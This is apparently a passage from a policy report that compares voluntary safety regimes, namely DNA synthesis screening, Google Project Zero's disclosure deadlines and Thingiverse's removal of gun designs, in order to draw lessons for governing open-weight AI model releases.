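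The consortium's founders claimed to hold 80 percent of the market between them, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). By 2022 the consortium had grown to 23 members, including companies in China and South Korea, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still puts its share at roughly 80 percent. New members may have joined about as fast as the market grew, or people may have kept repeating an old estimate.

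Members that cover 80 percent of the market may stop less than 80 percent of dangerous orders, because someone who knows that an order is suspicious has every reason to look for a supplier that won't check, rather than pick one at random. A few non-members can therefore undo much of the members' work.

Screening also puts members at a disadvantage by adding costs that non-members don't have. When software flags an order, a trained reviewer has to decide whether it is dangerous while the customer waits. Suppose the software flags one order in 20 and each review costs $100. Screening then adds an average of $5 per order, which is 2.5 percent of a $200 order but 10 percent of a $50 one. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen a long way since 2009, so screening costs make up a growing share of the price unless reviews get cheaper too.

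Joining the consortium does not guarantee that a supplier screens well. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that most of the suppliers they tested, including consortium members, had shipped DNA that screening should have stopped. This was one exercise, and suppliers may have improved since, but the consortium had no routine way to discover the problem. EBRC notes that a company must demonstrate its screening only when it joins.

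### Using the customers to reach non-members

The first American policy on DNA screening was voluntary guidance for suppliers, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in 2010. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. A supplier could still refuse to screen, but it would lose those customers. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a revision of the policy.

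The resulting system is workable, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, but it applies only to federally funded science. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) Private companies and individuals, the customers the government knows least about, can still buy from suppliers that do no screening.

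Only a law could cover every supplier in the country. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University writes that such proposals have gained ground partly because of the industry's own support and bipartisan concern about national security. The industry's support makes commercial sense, because a law would make non-members bear the costs that members already bear.

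Hopkins warns that established companies might shape such rules in their favour. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a uniform standard would prevent this and support innovation.

An American statute can't bind foreign suppliers, but many of them want American customers. Hopkins expects that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening further than diplomacy would, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. MacCarthy's proposal for Chinese AI models relies on the same leverage. This leverage should work better for DNA, because a foreign supplier has to ship DNA to each customer, while anyone can copy public model weights without the Chinese developer's cooperation.

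Government involvement has not settled what good screening is. From 13 October 2026, the federal standard was due to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised to provide before the deadline.

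### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

In the 1990s, many security researchers who found software flaws reported them privately to the company that made the software, and the company did nothing. Some responded by publishing everything at once, which forced the company to fix the flaw but left users exposed until it did. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise in which the researcher tells the company first, waits while it prepares a fix, and then publishes the details.

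Coordinated disclosure usually let the vendor decide how long a researcher should wait before publishing a flaw. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. Attackers were often finding the same flaws independently, but vendors had little reason to hurry when only they and a discreet researcher seemed to know about a flaw.

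Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, began work in 2014 with a fixed deadline. A vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team now waits another 30 days so that users have time to install the fix. Other organisations had already set deadlines, including the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University for reports of software flaws, which had used one of 45 days since 2000. Project Zero was unusual in having a full-time team of leading researchers who applied the same deadline to nearly every flaw they found.

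Some vendors objected to Google's deadline. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained publicly that this put customers at risk. The next month Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a fix nearly ready, but it kept the deadline and extended it to flaws found by the rest of the company (Google, 2015).

Vendors have mostly complied. Between the introduction of the grace period and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws that vendors had fixed or still had to fix. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3 percent, without a fix. One vendor became 40 percent faster over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. Schoen (2022) reports a similar result for 2019 to 2021, when vendors fixed 93.4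 percent of the 376 flaws the team had reported.

These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days has hardly changed from 85 percent in early 2015. Still, vendors that had often taken more than six months under the old arrangement were now usually finishing in three, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

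### Why the vendors followed

Vendors never had to agree to the deadline, because a researcher who has found a flaw can publish it without their permission. A vendor that rejects the deadline still has to meet it or let its customers learn that it left them exposed. Publishing takes the researcher almost no effort and often brings some credit. Few other voluntary rules have a penalty that is so easy to impose on someone who never agreed to them.

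Project Zero's consistency made the threat believable. By its own count, it extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. It reports flaws in Google's products through the same channels that outside researchers use, which weakens the suspicion that Google uses the deadline to hurt competitors. In 2018 it published a significant flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser when Microsoft missed the deadline, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2025 it also began a trial in which it names the affected product, without technical details, within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This lets customers know that the deadline period has started.

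Compliance also left vendors better off, because fixing a flaw improves the product and making software safer does not reduce sales. An open-weight developer that withholds a capability, however, gives its users a less useful model.

The deadline works less well on other outsiders. Brokers and government agencies that buy flaws to exploit them don't want them fixed, and researchers who sell to them ignore the arrangement. Volunteers who maintain small open-source projects may want to comply but be unable to, because they lack the large security teams of Microsoft and Apple, which together received almost half of Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021. AI models that find flaws by the thousand will make it even harder for these volunteers to comply.

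AI developers cannot simply copy the penalty. In software, the researcher enforces the norm by publishing the flaw, and Project Zero argues that this does little short-term harm because a single flaw is usually just one part of a working attack. If an open-weight developer threatened to publish a dangerous model unless its rivals showed restraint, carrying out the threat would cause the harm it wanted to prevent. An outside testing body could more sensibly tell a developer privately that its safeguards fail, allow a fixed period for repairs, and then announce the failure without explaining how to reproduce it. That would put pressure on a company with customers, provided the test came before the weights were public.

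The software deadline is also a rough guide to how long a staged release should last. Project Zero allows 90 days to fix one flaw and 30 more to install the fix. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, which can find many flaws, for 14 days.

### Thingiverse and printed guns

Thingiverse is a website where people share designs for 3D printers. MakerBot, the printer company that ran it, had rules against weapons but did little to enforce them. In December 2012, after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the company removed designs for gun parts.

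Within days Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, opened a rival site, Defcad, to host the files Thingiverse had removed. Wilson believed that people had a right to share gun designs, so the removal gave him a cause and an audience. But his group had been planning a printable gun for months and would probably have published one whatever Thingiverse did.

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed released the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take them down, saying that publishing them online might break arms export rules. The group complied, but by then copies were on The Pirate Bay and other file-sharing sites, where the order had no effect. The files remained easy to find during the years of litigation that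 followed over whether the government could restrict them.

The download count is a poor measure of how many people made a gun. Many downloaders were probably curious or making a political point, and a person with the file still needed a suitable printer, some skill and ammunition. No one has measured how many casual users gave up when the designs disappeared from Thingiverse. But after Civitai banned models of real people, researchers searched Hugging Face for the deleted files and found copies of only a minority. Thingiverse's ban may likewise have kept gun designs away from people who were not looking for them.

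Thingiverse also had trouble enforcing its own rule. In 2025, more than twelve years after the first removals, it introduced software to detect gun designs automatically, following pressure from Manhattan's district attorney. Some governments have acted against the files themselves. In 2015, New South Wales, Australia, made it a crime to possess digital blueprints for making a gun. Such a law applies even to people who never accepted a website's terms, but to enforce it, the police have to find out who has a copy.

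### What made outsiders follow

| Case | Benefit to members | Cost to outsiders of refusing | Shared bottleneck | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Better reputation, shared with non-members | Perhaps more outside scrutiny | None in the programme itself | Low: a rival needs a plant |
| DNA synthesis | Trust, but higher costs | Loss of federally funded customers, where the rule applies | The suppliers | Low: most customers need a supplier |
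| Software flaws | Faster repairs and credit for researchers | Public exposure in front of customers | The vendor, which issues the fix | High once someone publishes the flaw |
| Printed guns | Reputation of the website | None, and some gained an audience | None for the files | Very high |

Outsiders followed most readily when they would have lost customers by refusing. Software vendors would have had to explain an unrepaired flaw to their customers, and a DNA supplier that does not screen risks losing university laboratories as customers. Non-members in the chemical industry faced no comparable loss, because buyers of bulk chemicals mostly cared about price and quality. Defense Distributed wanted the attention that defiance brought, so disapproval did not deter it.

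Membership benefits had less influence than one might expect. Chemical companies valued Responsible Care enough to stay in it for decades, but it does not appear to have reduced their pollution. Such benefits encourage companies to join, but companies will meet the difficult requirements only if somebody can tell whether they have done so.

Large open-weight companies resemble DNA suppliers in some ways. Z.ai and Moonshot want business customers abroad, and a government or a large bank could refuse to use a model whose developer had not submitted it for independent testing. This might influence what those companies publish next, but attackers could still use models that a bank has not approved.

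Independent modifiers are more like the people who shared gun designs. They have few customers to lose, and anyone can copy their work perfectly at almost no cost. But most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest models, and a cloud company could check what its customers run, much as a DNA supplier checks its orders. That check wouldn't cover a model small enough to run on a laptop.
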